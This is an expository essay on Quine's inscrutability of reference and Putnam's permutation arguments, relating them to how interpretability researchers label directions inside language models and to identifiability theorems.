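# Quine's Inscrutability of Reference, Putnam's Permutation Argument and the Labels Given to Directions in Models

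## Reference, interpretation and the directions inside a model

The American philosopher W. V. Quine (1908–2000) argued for the inscrutability of reference, most famously in *Word and Object* (1960). According to this thesis, an interpreter can reassign a speaker's words to different things without changing anything the speaker would say, and no fact settles which assignment is right. Hilary Putnam (1926–2016) later gave a related argument about truth. If the objects in the world are swapped for one another in any way, and each word is reassigned to the objects that replaced its old ones, every true sentence is still true. Machine learning has since produced theorems that resemble these arguments. Identifiability theorems state how far the data that a system fits determine its internal representation, which is usually only up to some class of transformations. People who study these systems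 also attach words to parts of the representation, such as "French" to one and "is true" to another, but the theorems do not supply those words.

### What words stand for

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) describes reference as a relation between representations and the objects or properties they stand for. Names are the easiest case. "Kyoto" refers to a city, and "Mount Kilimanjaro" refers to a mountain. Concepts, mental maps and pictures can also refer, so it is not far-fetched to ask whether an internal state of a machine could too, though nobody should assume that it does.

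Logicians use an interpretation to describe how the words in a sentence like "Obama is a Democrat" connect with things. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic*, an interpretation consists of a domain, which is a non-empty set of the things the language is about, and a function that assigns each name a member of the domain and each one-place predicate a subset of it. That subset is the predicate's extension, the things it is true of. The ordinary reading assigns a certain man to "Obama" and the set of Democrats to "is a Democrat". A two-place predicate like "loves" gets a set of ordered pairs. An extension is just a set, so it doesn't specify what its members have in common.

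A sentence made of a name and a predicate is true under an interpretation if and only if the thing assigned to the name belongs to the set assigned to the predicate. Fixed rules then determine the truth values of longer sentences: "not" reverses the truth value, "and" requires both halves to be true, and "everything is such-and-such" requires every member of the domain to be such-and-such. So once the names and predicates have their assignments, every sentence of the language has a truth value.

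Now let the domain include mountains as well as people, let "Obama" refer to Mount Kilimanjaro, and let "is a Democrat" have as its extension the mountains over 5,000 metres. The sentence is still true, since Kilimanjaro is in that set. No English speaker means this. Logicians call a misreading that makes a sentence true a nonstandard or unintended model (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Model Theory*). (From here on, "model" instead means a trained system or a statistical model of data.) One true sentence therefore does little to fix what its words refer to. Quine and Putnam held that adding more sentences does not solve the problem. "Obama was once a senator" is false of the mountain if the other words keep their usual extensions, but a single one-to-one map, which Quine called a proxy function, can reassign all the words together and keep every true sentence true.

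An interpretation is one of very many possible assignments of referents to terms. Reference is the correct assignment, if there is one, and anyone who thinks there is needs to explain what makes it correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the two best-known explanations for names, neither of which was designed for lists of numbers such as the directions inside a model. On the older account, which goes back to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, a name refers to whatever uniquely fits a description in the speaker's mind. On the causal account, developed mainly by Saul Kripke, a name refers to the thing that was first given that name, at the start of a chain of uses.

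### From a text to a vector to a probability

A language model takes in a text and puts out a probability for each possible continuation. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2024) describes the steps. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4 cuts "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), adds information about the token's position, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers in which each position can draw on the ones before it. The vector at the last position therefore depends on the whole context. The model's parameters start out random, and training adjusts them over billions of steps to shrink the gap between the predicted next token and the real one, until the model gives "mat" a high probability after "The cat is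 on the". The vector of activations that the model computes from an input is its representation of that input.

Turning the final vector into probabilities takes one more step. In the notation of Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, f(x) is the vector for the context x, and g(y) is a vector that the model stores for each token y in its vocabulary. Multiply the two entry by entry and add up the products, and the result, the dot product f(x) · g(y), is the score of y in that context. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their sum makes them into probabilities:

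p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of exp(f(x) · g(y)) over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that vectors have two entries and that the vocabulary has three tokens. Let the context vector be (2, 1) and the token vectors be (1, 1) for "mat", (1, 0) for "sofa" and (−1, 0) for "of". The scores are 3, 2 and −2, which give probabilities of about 73%, 27% and under 1%.

The formula covers only the last vector, f(x). Much of the work on model internals concerns vectors from earlier layers, which affect the output only after further processing, so results about f(x) do not automatically apply to them.

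### Directions and the words people put on them

Different internal processes can produce the same behaviour. Millière and Buckner recall a thought experiment that Ned Block published in 1981, about a machine that converses like an adult because a large team has stored a reply to everything an examiner might ask. They report that most philosophers would not call the machine intelligent, and they conclude that test scores for language models have to be supplemented with evidence about how the models work inside.

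Much of that evidence concerns directions. A direction is a vector v in the same space as the representations, and reading a text x along it means computing v · f(x), which gives one number per text. Each coordinate is a special case, so in the toy example the direction (1, 0) gives the first entry. Researchers became interested in directions because differences between vectors turned out to be regular. In the word-embedding system Word2Vec, the vector for "king" plus that for "woman" minus that for "man" is close to the vector for "queen". Marconato and colleagues start from the similar fact that the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". The arithmetic gives only the step, which a person who knows English grammar may be tempted to label "superlative".

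One way to find and label a direction is to train a probe, a small classifier that works on the model's vectors. A researcher looking for English gathers texts already sorted into English and other languages, computes f(x) for each, and searches for a v and a threshold b such that v · f(x) is above b for the English texts and below it for the rest. If the search succeeds, the researcher labels v "English". Marconato and colleagues discuss a variant that sorts the texts by the model's own answers, appending the question "Is the text written in English?" to each text and checking whether "yes" or "no" is the more likely next token. In both cases the label comes from outside the model, either from the way the texts were sorted or from the wording of the question. If the English texts all happened to be news stories and all the others recipes, the label "news" would fit v equally well.

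In steering, a researcher adds a multiple of v to the representation while the model runs, replacing f(x) with f(x) + αv, and observes how the output changes. By the formula above, the score of each token y shifts by α v · g(y), which favors tokens whose vectors point along v over those whose vectors point against it. If the model starts writing French, the researcher labels v "French". Steering can show that a direction affects the output, which a probe cannot, because a probe may find a direction that separates the texts neatly but that the model never uses. However, a direction that makes the model write French may not be the one that represents French in the input, and the label "French" does not distinguish between them.

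The remaining method needs no hypothesis in advance. A researcher runs a large collection of texts through the model, ranks them by their reading along a direction, and looks at those at the top. If they are all in French, the researcher labels the direction "French". The label depends on which texts were in the collection and how far down the list the researcher reads, and several labels will usually fit the same top texts, such as "French", "a Romance language" or "text with accented letters".

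### Identifiability

Even if two separately trained models of the same form assign the same probability to every token after every text, their representations can differ. Here is the toy model again beside a second one.

| | Model A | Model B | Score in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context vector | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | |
| "mat" | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 3 |
| "sofa" | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | 2 |
| "of" | (−1, 0) | (−1, 1) | −2 |

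Model B's first context coordinate is the sum of Model A's two, and B's token vectors compensate for the change, so the two models always produce the same outputs. Someone who worked out what A's first coordinate tracks and gave B's first coordinate the same label would be labelling a mixture of A's two coordinates.

Identifiability is a limit on such differences. In plain words, a class of models is identifiable up to a certain kind of transformation if any two members that produce the same distribution have representations that differ, at most, by a transformation of that kind. Marconato and colleagues write the general condition as

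p_θ = p_θ′ ⟹ θ ~ θ′

where θ and θ′ are two settings of the model and ~ is a stated relation of equivalence. For representations one can spell it out with a set A of allowed transformations: if the distributions are the same, then f′(x) = a(f(x)) for some a in A, and the same a for every x. In the table a is the map that takes (u, v) to (u + v, v). Everything depends on how large A is. If it contains only the map that leaves each vector alone, the distribution fixes the numbers exactly. If it contains every one-to-one map, identifiability is close to an empty compliment. For next-token predictors that meet a condition on how varied their vectors are, A is the set of invertible linear maps, which can stretch, rotate and mix the coordinates.

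This compares one model with another. In a more ambitious use of the word, the comparison is with whatever generated the data. In *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning*, Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) assume that unobserved quantities, called latent variables, produce the observations, as the shape and colour of an object might produce an image. Let t be the true map from images back to their latent variables and t′ the map that a system learns. The system identifies the latent variables up to A if t′ = a ∘ t for some a in A, that is, if applying a to the true values always gives the learned ones. Ahuja and colleagues call identification up to permutation the gold standard. It recovers the true quantities but not their order, and they remark that the order does not matter for many later tasks. That seems right for an engineer who feeds all the numbers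 into another program, but an interpreter who wants to write "colour" beside one of them needs to know which one it is.

A theorem of this second sort assumes that the world contains the latent variables and that they generated the data in a specified way. We learn less about the world from a theorem that compares two models, because it assumes nothing about the world beyond the distribution.

### Three questions about a label

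In logic, the objects and sets in a structure come with tags that tie them to particular names and predicates, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts these tags as an essential part of the structure. The coordinates of a trained network have index numbers, and an interpreter adds any words. Saying that a coordinate has the label "colour" could raise at least three questions, which are easy to confuse.

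A system that has learned from pictures of coloured shapes might represent shape and colour in separate coordinates, or it might store two blends of them, as Model B stores a blend of Model A's entries. In the second case neither coordinate should be labelled "colour", though the label may fit some other direction in the space.

Even if the entries are separate, the interpreter still has to settle which description goes with which entry. Identification up to permutation guarantees that one entry tracks shape and another tracks colour, but it doesn't determine which is which. The interpreter can usually find out by changing the colour of the object in the picture and seeing which entry changes. But she is then relying on her prior knowledge of the object's colour, which the theorem does not provide.

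Even if the description "colour" is attached to the right coordinate, the number might stand for the colour of the object's surface, the light that reaches the camera, or the response of the camera's sensor. These change together in ordinary photographs, but new photographs can separate some of them, for instance by showing a white ball under red light. To that extent the case is one of underdetermination, where the available evidence does not decide between rival claims although there may be a fact that does. Quine made a stronger claim about words, called indeterminacy, that no fact decides between the rivals however much evidence comes in. His argument also applies to the interpreter's own word "colour", so writing that word beside the number cannot by itself settle what the number stands for.

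In the philosophers' arguments, the referents can change while every sentence keeps its truth value, much as in the theorems the vectors can change while every token keeps its probability. It is unclear whether the theorems leave open the same freedom that Quine and Putnam described. If they do, and if Quine was right, then neither more data nor a better probe could establish what a direction refers to, because there would be no fact to establish. If they don't, the theorems may describe something closer to the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, and what a direction refers to would be a separate question that might have an ordinary answer.

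## Quine's proxy functions and the inscrutability of reference

Quine gave two arguments for the inscrutability of reference, and they rest on different premises. In the better-known one, a linguist tries to find out what a single foreign word is true of. The other uses a proxy function to reinterpret every word of a language at once, and it doesn't depend on the language being foreign.

### A linguist and a rabbit

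In *Word and Object* Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has ever translated. A rabbit runs past, and one of them says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "Rabbit" and tests the guess by saying "Gavagai?" on other occasions to see whether people assent or dissent. He is sampling the sentence's stimulus meaning, Quine's term for the sensory stimulations that would prompt a speaker to assent to it and those that would prompt dissent. The match with "Rabbit" is never perfect. Quine suggested, for example, that speakers might recognise a local rabbit-fly from a distance, and so assent when the linguist sees only movement in the grass. But he thought the match close enough to accept "Rabbit", or "Lo, a rabbit", as a translation of the whole sentence.

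The linguist also wants to know what "gavagai" is true of when it occurs as a term, a word that applies to things. It could be true of rabbits, of rabbit stages (short slices of a rabbit's life), or of undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear or a foot that is still on the animal. Whenever one of these is present, so are the others, so the same stimulations would prompt assent whichever the word is true of. Ostension, or teaching a word by pointing, doesn't help either, because anyone who points at a rabbit is also pointing at a stage of it and at some part of it.

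The linguist cannot settle whether "gavagai" is true of rabbits, rabbit parts or rabbit stages by asking questions about sameness, because he has to ask them in the speakers' language and so must already have decided which of their expressions means "is the same as". Suppose he has chosen "blik". He points to a rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and uses "blik" to ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. If "blik" means "is the same as", a yes counts in favor of rabbits over rabbit parts, because the ear and the foot are different parts. If it means "belongs to the same animal as", a speaker whose word "gavagai" is true of rabbit parts would also say yes. Likewise, if the linguist points to the animal in the morning and again in the afternoon, a yes could mean that it is the same rabbit or that these are two stages of one rabbit.

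Counting gives the linguist no independent check on what a word refers to, since he would first have to translate the numerals and plural endings. Quine thought that identity, plurals, pronouns and words like "all" and "some" form one system, which has to be translated as a whole. He thought there were tests for "not" and "and", but no comparable test for "is the same as". For example, a syllable means "not" if adding it turns sentences that people assent to into sentences that they dissent from.

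Quine gave a real example from Japanese in the essay "Ontological Relativity" (1968). The Japanese phrase for "five oxen" has a numeral, a word called a classifier, and a word for oxen. One can group the classifier with the numeral, as a form of "five" used for counting animals, and take the last word to be true of each ox. Or one can group the classifier with the last word, so that the last word works like the English "cattle" and the classifier like "head of". Both analyses give "five oxen" as the translation of the whole phrase.

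Quine worked out a trade-off for one phrase and sketched one for "gavagai", but he did not write out a complete manual in which "gavagai" is true of rabbit parts and the rest of the translation still fits. Gareth Evans and Crispin Wright later doubted that anyone could. David Lewis held that rabbits are in any case better candidates for reference than their undetached parts.

### Words and whole sentences

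In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine (1992) distinguished the inscrutability of reference from his more famous thesis, the indeterminacy of translation. The inscrutability of reference concerns words, and by then he thought "indeterminacy of reference" would have been a better name for it. Two linguists can disagree about what the words in a sentence refer to and still translate the whole sentence the same way, because their disagreements cancel out. Quine called this "trivial and indisputable".

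The indeterminacy of translation concerns whole sentences. It holds that two translation manuals can both fit everything the speakers do, yet translate some sentence into English sentences that are not interchangeable, with differences in how they translate other sentences making up for it. Quine considered this the serious and controversial thesis, but he had no real example of it, because linguists rarely translate a language from scratch and nobody is going to do it successfully twice for the same language. He found it ironic that "gavagai" had become the logo of the indeterminacy of translation, since as a sentence it translates firmly as "Lo, a rabbit" and only its reference as a term is open. A reader who doubts that whole sentences are indeterminate therefore still has to deal with the argument about words.

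### Three objects and one map

Proxy functions provide the general recipe that the rabbit example lacks. Take a world with three things in it. Two of them, a and b, are rabbits, and c is a hen. The rabbit a chases the hen, and nothing else chases anything. The language has three names, "Ada", "Bo" and "Cy", and the predicates "rabbit" and "chases". Now let f be the map that sends a to b, b to c, and c to a, and apply f to whatever each word stood for:

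| Word | Original interpretation | Transported interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Ada" | a | b |
| "Bo" | b | c |
| "Cy" | c | a |
| "rabbit" | a and b | b and c |
| "chases" | the pair (a, c) | the pair (b, a) |

"Ada is a rabbit" was true because "Ada" referred to a and "rabbit" was true of a. It is still true, because "Ada" now refers to b and "rabbit" is now true of b and c. "Cy is a rabbit" was false and is still false, because "Cy" now refers to a and "rabbit" is no longer true of a. "Ada chases Cy" was true because "chases" was true of the pair (a, c), and it is still true because "chases" is now true of (b, a). "Cy chases Ada" was false because "chases" was not true of (c, a), and it is still false because "chases" is not now true of (a, b).

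General sentences also keep their truth values. "Some rabbit chases something that is not a rabbit" was true because a chased c, and it is true now because "chases" relates b to a. "Every rabbit chases something" was false because the rabbit b chased nothing, and it is false now because "rabbit" is true of the hen, which "chases" does not relate to anything.

The reassignment works only if it covers every name and predicate. If "Cy" moves to a while "rabbit" keeps its old extension, "Cy is a rabbit" becomes true. If the names and "rabbit" move but "chases" keeps its old extension, "Ada chases Cy" becomes false. The map does not have to preserve who chases whom, because "chases" is reinterpreted too. In the original sense of "chases", a chases c, but b, the proxy of a, does not chase a, the proxy of c. A map that preserved all the relations without reinterpretation would be an automorphism,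 and the only automorphism of this world is the map that leaves everything in place.

The same thing happens in any language of this kind, however large. Let f be a one-to-one map from the original domain onto a domain of proxies. If a name referred to x, let it refer to f(x). If a predicate F was true of certain things, let it be true of their proxies, and treat pairs in the same way. Then, for every x in the domain,

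F is true of x originally ⟺ F is true of f(x) after the transport

This covers the simplest sentences. Sentences about identity keep their truth values because f(x) and f(y) are the same thing only if x and y are. Sentences built with "not", "and" or "or" keep theirs because their parts do. Sentences that begin with "everything" keep theirs because the new domain consists entirely of proxies, so all of its members satisfy the rest of the sentence if and only if all the old ones did. Longer sentences are built from shorter ones in these same ways, so every sentence of the language keeps its truth value.

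The proof needs f to be one-to-one. Suppose another map left a and b alone but sent c to a. "Rabbit" would still be true of a and b, "Cy" would refer to a, and the false sentence "Cy is a rabbit" would become true. In this small world, merging any two things changes the truth value of some sentence, since one predicate or the other is true of only one of them. Quine pointed out that merging is harmless when a theory doesn't need to distinguish the things merged. For example, Kurt Gödel gave each expression of a formal language a number as its code in proving his incompleteness theorem. If a theory doesn't need to distinguish the expressions from their numbers, the same proxies can serve for both.

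### From truth to evidence

So far this is elementary logic, and it shows only that truth does not single out one interpretation. Quine wanted the stronger result that no evidence does, so he added the premise that evidence bears on whole sentences. Observation sentences, like "There's a rabbit", are sentences on which competent speakers can agree on the spot, and they are associated with certain stimulations. Other sentences are connected to them by logic. A proxy function changes neither the stimulations nor the logical connections, so if these are all the evidence there is, nothing favors the original interpretation. In Quine's example from *Pursuit of Truth*, the name of a cat, "Tabitha", could refer to the whole cosmos minus the cat, provided that "is asleep" is true of the cosmos minus any sleeper and the rest of the language is reinterpreted in the same way. Many philosophers reply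 that Quine has left out causes, because the cat, not the rest of the cosmos, makes people say "Tabitha".

Even if it makes no difference which objects a theory is about, Quine held that the theory needs objects to link its predicates. His example is the sentence "A white cat is facing a dog and bristling". Someone could try to say this without mentioning any object, by reporting that there is cat here, white here, dog-facing here and bristling here, much as one says that it is raining. But that report would also be correct if the cat were black and a white hen stood beside it. To say that the cat, the whiteness and the bristling go together, a speaker needs to say that *something* is a cat and white and facing a dog and bristling. The cosmos minus the cat can link these predicates as well as the cat can, as long as every predicate is adjusted to match.

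This is why Quine claimed that structure is what matters to a theory. He described objects as "neutral nodes": a theory needs them to connect its sentences, but it doesn't matter what they are. He thought one could exchange cats for their cosmic complements without losing any prediction, though doing so would be gratuitous.

He also cited a more drastic reinterpretation, which follows from a theorem of Leopold Löwenheim and Thoralf Skolem, strengthened by David Hilbert and Paul Bernays. Given a theory with finitely many axioms in a standard logical form, one can reinterpret its predicates so that it is about only the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and all its truths remain true. This is not a proxy function, because a theory may be about more things than there are whole numbers, as a theory of the irrational numbers is, and then no one-to-one map could pair those things with the whole numbers.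 Quine conceded that nobody could have arrived at science under such an interpretation.

### What reference is relative to

Quine concluded that statements about reference are relative to a manual of translation. A linguist who says in English that "gavagai" refers to rabbits has chosen a manual that pairs it with "rabbit" over rival manuals. We can then ask what the English word "rabbit" refers to. Proxy functions apply to English too, so a perverse interpreter could translate a neighbour's "rabbit" as "the cosmos minus a rabbit". An answer in a third language would only raise the question again about that language.

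In "Ontological Relativity" Quine proposed to stop this regress by "acquiescing in our mother tongue" and taking its words at face value. In the terms of *Pursuit of Truth*, the speaker chooses the manual that translates each word of the home language into itself. Then "rabbit" denotes rabbits, "whatever they are", as Quine put it.

Quine says that his own word "rabbit" refers to rabbits. He also says that, on a suitable manual, one could correctly take his neighbour Smith's word "rabbit" to refer to cabbages, although Quine and Smith do not differ physically or in their behaviour in any way that matters. According to *Quine's Indeterminacy* (2014), these claims can look inconsistent because we read claims about reference as descriptions of a link between Smith's word and things in the world. For Quine, a claim about what Smith's word refers to is entirely a claim about how to map Smith's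 words onto one's own so that the observable behaviour comes out right, and more than one such mapping can be correct.

That makes Quine consistent, but someone who wanted to know what makes "rabbit" refer to rabbits learns only that English speakers may repeat the word. This answer also works only for words. An interpreter can take "rabbit" at face value because it belongs to her language, but a direction inside a trained model belongs to no language, so she needs a manual for it from the start.

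### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

A theory is underdetermined when the evidence also fits rival theories. This happens often in science, and usually nobody concludes that there is no fact about which theory is true. Quine took an extreme example from Henri Poincaré. In one theory, space is infinite and rigid bodies keep their size as they move. In the other, space is a finite sphere and all bodies shrink uniformly as they move away from its center. Every possible observation fits both theories. The indeterminacy that Quine claimed for translation and reference is different, because it would remain even for someone who had all the facts.

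Noam Chomsky objected in the late 1960s that Quine had described only ordinary underdetermination, since a linguist's hypotheses go beyond the evidence just as a physicist's do. If physicists may still take their best theory to be true, it is unclear why linguists may not.

In *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation* (1970), Quine argued that the indeterminacy of translation comes on top of the underdetermination of physical theory by data. Suppose that two physical theories, A and B, fit all possible data, and that we adopt A. We could still translate a foreign physicist as believing A or as believing B, and Quine saw no further fact that would make one translation right. In physics, we can at least say, by our own lights, that the world is as A describes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Quine traces this attitude to his naturalism, the view that there is no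 standpoint outside science from which to judge what is real. Having accepted A, a naturalist treats its objects as real, but nothing in A corresponds to the difference between the two translations.

A proxy function is also a poor example of underdetermination because it doesn't clearly produce a rival theory. Poincaré's finite space has a center and the infinite space has no counterpart to it, so the two theories are real rivals. But a theory about cats and the same theory reinterpreted to be about their cosmic complements have exactly the same sentences, and Quine thought they hardly deserve to count as two theories.

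Some of Quine's readers have found his distinction less clean. Martin and Smith (1974) divided his doctrine into two theses. The first, about evidence, is that inferences from observation to theory involve guesswork, and on their reading Quine accepted that this affects every other kind of theory as well as translation. The second, which is metaphysical, is that translation is relative to a manual. If they are right, Chomsky's complaint is justified against the thesis about evidence, and anything peculiar to Quine must come from the metaphysical thesis.

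Quine and Chomsky disagree mainly about which facts could make a translation right or wrong. In *Pursuit of Truth* Quine allowed only speakers' dispositions to observable behaviour. He agreed with critics that his indeterminacy thesis depends on behaviourism, but said that "in linguistics one has no choice" but to be a behaviourist, because children learn language by watching other people's behaviour and having their own corrected. This argument seems too quick. It shows that a child's evidence is behavioural, but not that what the child ends up with contains nothing more than that evidence, and Chomsky assumes in his own research that it contains a good deal more. Elsewhere Quine put the test in terms of physics, and asked whether two manuals are compatible with all the same distributions of physical states. That criterion is harder to dismiss because it covers brains as well as behaviour.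 But Quine then has to show that no physical fact supports one manual over the other, and he can't show this just by pointing out that all the sentences keep their truth values.

### Do the proxies really fit the same evidence?

In *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference* (1994), Steven Reynolds accepted Quine's account of the evidence for the sake of argument and asked whether reinterpretations by proxy functions are consistent with that evidence. Reynolds used a function f that sends London to Mount Everest, Everest to the Moon and the Moon to London, and leaves everything else alone. "London" then refers to Everest, and "is foggy" is true of the proxy of any foggy thing. "London is foggy" now means "f(London) is such that its f-inverse is foggy", where the f-inverse of a thing is the thing that f sends to it.

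If you received strong but misleading evidence that Everest does not exist, you would still assent to "London is foggy" on foggy days in London, but not to the long sentence, because you would think that "f(London)" refers to nothing. So the two sentences have the same truth value, but you would not assent to them under the same stimulations. Putnam made the truth values agree in every possible world by having f swap objects only in worlds that contain all three. Reynolds replied that this doesn't help, since a person who stopped believing in Everest would also stop believing that the two sentences must agree.

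He then tried to repair the argument. One could choose proxies whose existence nobody can easily doubt, by sending London to 1, Everest to 2, the Moon to 3 and each natural number n to n + 3. But Quine thought that even mathematics is open to revision in the light of experience. The conclusion would also be much weaker. Instead of showing that "London" might refer to anything at all, the argument would show only that it refers either to London or to something whose existence no experience could properly make us doubt. A better repair is to let f(London) be Everest if Everest exists and London otherwise. A translator who lost her belief in Everest would then take f(London) to be London, and she would keep assenting to the long sentence on foggy days.

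Even so, Reynolds argued, the logical connections differ. From "London is foggy" people infer that something is London and that something is foggy. From the long sentence they can also infer that something is f(London), which they cannot infer from the original. The philosopher Alexander George suggested a reply: the same mismatch would appear if f mapped everything to itself, so it cannot have anything to do with reference. Reynolds granted that the mismatch does not show the reassignment to be wrong. However, Quine argued that rival assignments of reference are equally good *because* the resulting translations are equally good, and the translations turn out not to be. Saving the argument would require separating evidence about reference from evidence about translation, which is awkward for a philosopher who held that evidence bears only on whole sentences.

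A defender of Quine could deny that the linguist has to offer the long sentence as a translation. Quine did say that compensating interpretations of the words can leave the translation of the sentence "identical". On that view the linguist translates "London is foggy" as "London is foggy" but has an odd theory of what the words in it refer to. Reynolds considered this reply too. John Wallace had shown how to recover the ordinary translation by adding to the linguist's theory an axiom that describes f, but the long sentence can still be derived after the axiom is added. This last step looks like the weakest in Reynolds's case, because any theory of a language has clumsy consequences, and a linguist could reasonably decline to use them as translations. The point about Everest is harder to answer. It shows that preserving all the truth values does not by itself preserve all the evidence, so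 anyone who argues that the evidence is preserved because the truth values are has to choose the map carefully.

Reynolds also objected to a style of reply he found in Putnam, which applies a proxy function to the objection itself, so that the critic's words are reinterpreted along with everything else. Quine could use this reply to defend his view. But he was trying to persuade people to give up the ordinary view of reference, and someone who still holds that view has no reason to accept the reinterpretation.

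## Putnam's permutation and model-theoretic arguments

Quine began with a language whose sentences already had truth values, and he reassigned the words' referents without changing those values. Putnam's 1977 argument assumes less, because it starts with a theory that might be false as people ordinarily read it. Putnam argued that if the world contains enough things, some assignment of them to the theory's words makes the theory true. The mathematician Max Newman had made nearly the same point in 1928, in a criticism of Bertrand Russell.

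### Newman's objection to Russell

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) Russell held that we know only the structure of the things that cause our perceptions. He thought we can tell how the relations among those things arrange them, but not what the relations are like in themselves. Two relations have the same structure if the things they relate can be paired one-to-one so that one relation holds between two things exactly when the other holds between their partners. "Is the mother of", among a woman, her daughter and her daughter's daughter, has the same structure as "is directly above" among the three floors of a house.

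Newman objected that a claim about structure alone is nearly empty. Suppose Russell claims that some relation with this structure holds among three unseen things. Logicians count any set of ordered pairs as a relation. If the three things are a shoe, a planet and a hen, the set that contains the pairs (shoe, planet) and (planet, hen) is a relation with the required structure, so Russell's claim is true. We could form such a set from any three things, so we learn from the claim only how many there are. Russell could have answered that he meant a real or important relation and not an arbitrary set of pairs, but then he would have been claiming to know something about the relation besides its structure. He conceded Newman's objection in a letter to him.

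Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, credited Newman with anticipating Putnam's argument in everything except some mathematical detail. But Putnam applied the point to language. Russell had claimed that there is *some* relation of a certain kind. Putnam considered a theory containing particular words, like "cat" and "chases", and asked what stops those words from having whatever extensions would make the theory true.

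### A theory and a world of the same size

In *Realism and Reason*, Putnam (1977) criticized a view he called metaphysical realism. According to this view, the world is independent of how anyone represents it, and there is one determinate relation of reference between words and pieces of the world. Truth is therefore distinct from evidence, and even an ideal theory, one that passed every test and was as simple and elegant as anyone could wish, might be false. Putnam, who had been a metaphysical realist himself, argued that it makes no sense to suppose that such a theory could be false.

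Putnam used model theory, the branch of logic that studies interpretations. He considered an ideal theory that is consistent and implies that there are infinitely many things, and he assumed that the world does contain infinitely many. By a version of the completeness theorem, the theory is true under some interpretation, whose domain can have any infinite size and can contain numbers or anything else. We can therefore choose a domain exactly as large as the world and pair its members one-to-one with the things in the world. If each word of the theory then refers to the partners of whatever it referred to before, the theory is true of the world.

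A finite example shows how little the theory needs to have to do with the world. Take again the world of two rabbits, a and b, and a hen, c, where only a chases c, and consider a theory with the following sentences. Ada, Bo and Cy are three different things, and there is nothing else. Cy is a rabbit, but Ada and Bo are not. Cy chases Ada and Bo, and nothing else chases anything. If the names refer to a, b and c and the predicates have their ordinary extensions, the theory is wrong about every rabbit and every chase. But it is consistent, and it is true under an interpretation about the numbers 1, 2 and 3. Pairing 1 with a, 2 with b and 3 with c carries that interpretation over to the animals:

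| Word | Interpretation in numbers | Interpretation in animals |
|---|---|---|
| "Ada" | 1 | a |
| "Bo" | 2 | b |
| "Cy" | 3 | c |
| "rabbit" | 3 | c |
| "chases" | the pairs (3, 1) and (3, 2) | the pairs (c, a) and (c, b) |

Every sentence of the theory is now true of the animals, and "rabbit" is true only of the hen. Any of the six ways to pair the three numbers with the three animals would have worked. None would have worked if the theory had contained the sentence "There are four things".

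Such an interpretation fits both the observations and the theory, and Putnam saw nothing else that could count against it. If the ideal theory contains the sentence "There is a cow in front of me" for a certain time, then to the speaker it will seem exactly as if there is a cow there, and the new interpretation makes the sentence true. If observation has falsified the sentence, the theory contains its negation, and the new interpretation makes the sentence false. The interpretation fits the theory because Putnam constructed it to do so.

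Lewis showed that the argument needs neither the theorem from model theory nor the assumption that the theory is ideal. It needs only the claim that almost any world can satisfy almost any theory, where the exceptions are worlds with too few things and theories that contradict themselves. For a consistent theory, this claim follows from the sort of relabelling in the table. The argument works for any consistent theory, including a bad one.

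The argument does not show that the ideal theory is true when its words have their usual extensions. Bas van Fraassen's *Putnam's Paradox* (1997) gives an example in which the language has one predicate, "water", and the theory contains, for every number N, the sentence that at least N things are water and at least N things are not. If every sample of water is a finite collection of molecules, and there are only finitely many water molecules, then only finitely many things are water and the theory is false. Putnam's method makes it true by letting "water" be true of infinitely many other things. To conclude that the theory really is true, Putnam needs the premise that nothing makes the word "water" refer to water.

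An ideal theory could still be mistaken only about the size of the world, and later in the same address Putnam argued that even this depends on the choice of theory. He imagined a world that is just a straight line. One description of the line includes points as well as segments. Another includes only segments whose ends lie at rational positions, and constructs points out of sets of segments. The second description has as many basic objects as there are whole numbers, and the first has more. If the two descriptions are equally good, the question of how many things the line contains has no answer. This is a separate argument, and a more stubborn realist would reject its premise that the descriptions are equally good.

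### Cats that are cherries

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam turned from theories to the meanings of sentences. Someone who understands "A cat is on a mat" knows in which circumstances it would be true, not only whether it is true. Philosophers describe such circumstances using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. A predicate's intension is the function that gives its extension in each possible world. A critic of Quine might hope that truth values in all possible worlds can settle what a predicate refers to, even though truth values in the actual world cannot.

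Putnam removed this hope with an example. He defined two predicates, "cat*" and "mat*", whose extensions depend on what is going on in the world in question:

| Case | Cats* are | Mats* are |
|---|---|---|
| Some cat is on some mat, and some cherry is on some tree | cherries | trees |
| Some cat is on some mat, and no cherry is on any tree | cats | mats |
| No cat is on any mat | cherries | quarks |

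"A cat is on a mat" and "A cat* is on a mat*" are true in exactly the same possible worlds. In top-row worlds, the first is true because a cat is on a mat, and the second is true because a cherry is on a tree. In middle-row worlds, both are true because a cat is on a mat. In bottom-row worlds, the first is false because no cat is on a mat, and the second is false because a cherry is never on a quark. In the actual world there are cats on mats and cherries on trees, so "cat*" is true of cherries and "mat*" is true of trees.

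These definitions protect only the one sentence. "A cat* is furry" is false, for instance, so someone who reads "cat" as "cat*" has to adjust the other words too, as with any proxy function. Putnam (1981), in the appendix to *Reason, Truth and History*, proved that the adjustments can be made all at once. Begin with the intended interpretation, which gives each predicate an extension in every possible world. For each world w, choose a permutation P_w, which is a one-to-one map of the things in that world onto themselves. Then define a new interpretation:

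new extension of F in w = the things P_w(x), for every x in the old extension of F in w

The permutation applies to pairs and longer sequences in the same way. Within any one world it is an ordinary proxy function, so every sentence keeps its truth value there. Every sentence is therefore true in the same possible worlds under both interpretations. The permutation can differ from world to world, so "cat" can be true of cherries in one world and of cats in another.

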